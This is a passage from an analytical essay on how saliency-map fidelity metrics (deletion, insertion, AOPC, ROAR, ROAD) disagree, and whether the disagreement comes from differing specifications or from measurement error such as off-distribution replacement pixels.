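- They may share a concept but specify it differently, for example by testing single features or pairs.
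- They may want to measure the same quantity, with at least one of them measuring it badly.

They think different specifications best explain the differences among the eight metrics. All eight score a map using the model's outputs, so the researchers who use them seem to share a standard. Because each rewritten metric matches its original exactly, the metrics differ in their definitions, whatever errors they also produce.

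This argument is weaker than it looks. Their conditions admit only metrics that use the model's outputs, so a metric based on its internal computation could not have appeared among the eight. They do limit their conclusion to output-based metrics. A metric can also fit their formula exactly and still have measurement error. Suppose two researchers both want to know what a network would do without the evidence in one region, and one fills the region with black and the other with grey. Both metrics fit the formula, but the researchers are trying to measure the same thing, and at least one fill is a poor substitute for missing evidence. If one researcher instead wanted to know the effect of a black fill and the other the effect of a grey fill, the formulas would specify different quantities and neither would be in error. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this, saying that the choice of replacement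 can belong to either the specification or the measurement.

Their other argument doesn't depend on the formula. Readers can take the numbers in a map as predictions of how the output would change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out the top few features. Someone who picks out features may mean that the model needed them or that they would have been enough. A map has to be accurate about something in particular, so requiring accuracy doesn't specify which reading to test. The OR function supports this, because each of the two maps is correct under its own definition.

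Shanklin and colleagues use credit denials to show how a setting can narrow the choice. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in a denial notice. It compares the applicant with an approved profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile close to the approval threshold, since the notice should show where the applicant fell short. One example in the official guidance similarly compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allowed for such a profile, but their illustration used a favourable one at the 75th percentile of each predictor. It is harder to decide how to treat factors that act together. Dividing a joint effect among them avoids counting it twice, but the notice may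 then leave out a mistake that the applicant could correct. Measuring the effect of correcting one factor at a time shows no effect for either of two bad factors when each alone would trigger the penalty. The guidance doesn't say which approach to use, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the matter open.

The lender therefore gets an answer about the approved profile but none about interactions, which distinguish the two maps of the OR function. The fourth view is limited because it can show a lender which choice still needs a reason but can't supply that reason.

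### What agreement between metrics can show

Once a researcher has chosen a specification, she still needs evidence that a metric measures it. One kind is convergent evidence, which is agreement between different measures of the same property. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, while validity involves agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. They see the two as regions on a continuum, because the independence of methods is a matter of degree.

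Tomsett and colleagues classify agreement between metrics as internal consistency, a form of reliability. But their comparisons fall at different points on Campbell and Fiske's continuum from reliability to validity. Comparing two runs of AOPC with fresh random colours would be close to a pure test of reliability. AOPC with random colours and AOPC with the dataset mean differ a little more, and F and AOPC differ more still. The weak correlations between F and AOPC on CIFAR-10 are therefore relevant to validity, because they suggest that at least one of the two metrics fails to measure the property both are supposed to measure.

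Campbell and Fiske add that researchers should consider how reliable each measure is when interpreting such a correlation. This matters for F because its noise would lower its correlation with AOPC even if both measured the same thing.

Strong agreement can mislead too, because measures that share a method may share its faults. Campbell and Fiske give an example from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates were probably rating how much they approved of a child. Someone who saw only the 0.74 might have concluded that courtesy and honesty nearly always go together.

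The same thing could happen with two saliency metrics that both black out pixels. In this made-up example, each score is the sum of three unrelated components: fidelity, a fault that both metrics share, and an error specific to that metric.

| | Different methods | Shared method |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from fidelity | 1 | 1 |
| Variance from the shared fault | 0 | 3 |
| Variance from each metric's own error | 1 | 1 |
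| Correlation between the two metrics | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of each metric with fidelity | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The pair that agrees more is less valid. Its metrics share a fault that adds to their covariance exactly as fidelity does, and we can't tell from the 0.80 how much each contributes.

To separate them, Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, ideally even when the different traits are measured by the same method. The 1934 ratings fail this last test badly. The approach is nearly seventy years old, but Marsh et al. (2025), who discuss an extended version, describe it as still highly cited.

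A simple version for saliency metrics would use a random pixel order, which has no fidelity but still gets a higher AOPC on fragile images. A researcher could correlate a real map's AOPC across images with the random order's AOPC, and with a metric that removes no pixels, such as precision on mosaics of photographs. If the first correlation is higher, most of the variation in AOPC probably reflects how fragile each image is.

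Campbell and Fiske warn that researchers will often find no agreement between two methods, and they offer three explanations: both methods may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. In the third case, the failure can lead researchers to better concepts instead of to abandoning the test. This explanation is close to what Shanklin and colleagues say about fidelity. The first two explanations are about faulty measurement, and there is also good evidence for them.

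### Images the network has never seen

Replacing pixels can produce off-distribution images (images unlike the network's training data), and different replacements may distort a metric in different ways. If this explained most of the disagreement, researchers could look for a better way to replace pixels without redefining fidelity.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They used more than 15 saliency methods to make maps for over 2,000 photographs from a standard network trained on ImageNet, then computed deletion scores with several replacements, including single values, added noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods varied greatly with the replacement. Insertion, which they tested with 11 replacements on 14,000 maps, gave much more stable rankings.

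Picard and colleagues don't count that stability in insertion's favour. Insertion starts from an image made up entirely of replacement values, so many of the images it uses are unlike the training data. They measured each image's distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far away, compared with about 20% of the deletion score. They conclude that insertion mostly rewards maps that bring the network back to familiar images quickly. If so, the 11 versions of insertion agree partly because they share a fault, as the two metrics in the made-up example do. But the distances alone don't show that insertion's ranking is wrong, because a network may handle some unfamiliar images sensibly.

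Another of their results supports Shanklin and colleagues, although Picard and colleagues present it as more evidence of instability. They prove that the best saliency method depends on the replacement even for a linear model. With zero as the replacement, the best deletion scores go to gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion. With added random noise, they go to the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. (The noise in their formula is never negative, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight would raise the output. The second result therefore seems to need the opposite sign for such features.)

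For the model $3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5), setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so a good saliency map should rank $x_2$ first. Lowering each feature by 0.5 instead reduces the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so a good map should rank $x_1$ first. Unfamiliar inputs can't be distorting either result, because a linear model behaves the same way everywhere. Zero replacement measures how much each feature contributes in total, while a small shift measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. These are different specifications of fidelity, so a better way of replacing features could not make both rankings correct.

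For photographs, Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without producing strange images, but they found that existing replacements achieve one goal at the expense of the other. The replacements that lowered the network's raw outputs most also moved images furthest from the training data. Even when a replacement filled the whole image, the network still predicted a class with high confidence in most cases.

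Realistic filling has a different drawback because it can restore the evidence that was removed. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, a program that fills in the background will put more snow there. Picard and colleagues instead use a replacement image, adjusted until the activity feeding the network's last layer is as close to zero as possible. This image achieves a better balance on their two scales. Those scales measure how good a replacement is, so a researcher would still need maps with known answers to find out whether using it ranks saliency methods correctly.

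### The breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* provides evidence for both explanations. The study used 1,022 breast scans, 116 of them for testing, and a network that sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant with an accuracy of 0.57. It compared seven saliency methods using four ways of removing a patch. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

| | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
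|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

The study concludes that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. The table supports a narrower claim. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM have the two best scores in every column, and where they change places their confidence intervals overlap. What changes most is how far the good methods are from a random order, from 0.009 with black patches to 0.176 with attention masking. (The paper also reports two different attention-masking scores for a method called GMAR, 0.412 in one place and 0.445 in another, which leaves it unclear whether GMAR or HiResCAM came last.)

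This fits the measurement-error explanation, since black patches and attention masking are both meant to remove a patch's evidence, and black patches do it far worse. But on this dataset the error mostly hides differences between the methods, and it doesn't make a bad method look good.

A second comparison in the same study fits the specification explanation better. Grad-CAM makes a map for one class, such as malignant, while some attention-based methods make one map for the whole decision. To compare them fairly, the researchers also averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes. With attention masking, averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475. Grad-CAM had beaten a method that shows only the last layer's attention (0.407), but it now lost to that method by more than the confidence intervals could explain. Neither the network nor the removal procedure had changed.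 A map of the evidence for malignancy is meant to show something different from a map of the evidence for any class, so a researcher has to decide which she wants before she can say whether Grad-CAM is the better method.

### ROAD, an attempted repair

If replacement values cause much of the disagreement between metrics, better values should reduce it. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight saliency methods: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) and three modified versions of each.

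Rong and colleagues first found a flaw in ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the removed pixels are on the object's side, and the retrained network can learn the answer from where pixels are missing. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad MoRF score. To measure how much the shapes reveal, they trained a network only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels a map had selected. It predicted the correct class almost 80% of the time for one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

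Their fix, ROAD (short for "remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, then adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. ROAD doesn't train a new network, so it took 33 seconds to score one saliency method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

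The table gives rank correlations between different ways of ordering the eight methods:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

In the retraining test with a fixed colour, IG-SG, a version of Integrated Gradients, had the worst MoRF result and the best LeRF result of the four Integrated Gradients methods. With the neighbour average, it had the best result of the four in both orders.

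This is the clearest evidence that measurement error causes part of the disagreement. Rong and colleagues changed only what replaced the removed pixels, and two metrics that had been unrelated then agreed fairly well. They suggest that much of the original conflict arose because the shapes of the removed regions leaked information. That is plausible for retrained networks, which can learn to use those shapes. A network that isn't retrained can't learn to do this, so the rise in agreement from 0.01 to 0.58 probably comes more from the images looking less strange.

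The higher correlations don't show that the new rankings are right, because all of them now depend on the same method of filling holes. Averaging the neighbours changes little in a smooth area, so a map that correctly marks a patch of plain colour might be underrated in both orders. The new replacement also changes the specification slightly, because the metric now measures what a pixel adds beyond its surroundings, which may not be what a user wants to know.

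Some disagreement remained after the repair, and Rong and colleagues doubt that anyone should try to remove all of it. One saliency method might be better at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding the most important ones, and MoRF and LeRF should rank those two methods differently. On their results, poor replacements account for much of the conflict between MoRF and LeRF, and different specifications may account for some of the rest. No replacement could resolve the conflict in the OR example, because setting a feature to zero already removes it perfectly.

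### What the designer of a metric should declare

A user can't tell a difference in specification from a measurement error unless the designer says what the metric was supposed to measure. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, found that designers often leave this out. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Drawing on eleven surveys of the field, they propose that every paper introducing a metric should include a one-page card with twelve entries:

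- **Identity:** the metric's name, the property it targets, and whether the evidence comes from automatic tests, ordinary users or experts at work.
- **Scope:** the kind of model and data, and the assumptions behind the metric.
- **Validation:** whether code is available, what tests the metric has passed, how a saliency method could score well without being better, and known failures.
- **Relationships:** how the metric relates to others for the same property, which to prefer when they conflict and why, and when not to use it.

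Their sample card, for deletion, covers several of the problems above. It lists the assumption that the replacement is meaningful and doesn't "artificially break the model". It warns that a saliency method could score well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, and that deletion can mislead when features are redundant. If deletion and insertion conflict, it recommends deletion for users who need to know which features the model needs, such as safety auditors. This recommendation ties the choice of metric to a purpose, as Shanklin and colleagues would want.

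The card also wrongly describes a high deletion score as good, when a lower area is better. The template makes this mistake easy because none of its twelve entries is for the formula or for which direction is better. It also has no entry specifically for the comparisons or the aggregation rule. A card for AOPC could name fidelity as the target property and be filled in correctly, and a reader still might not learn whether the metric stops after one step or three, which is enough to change the winner on the OR function.
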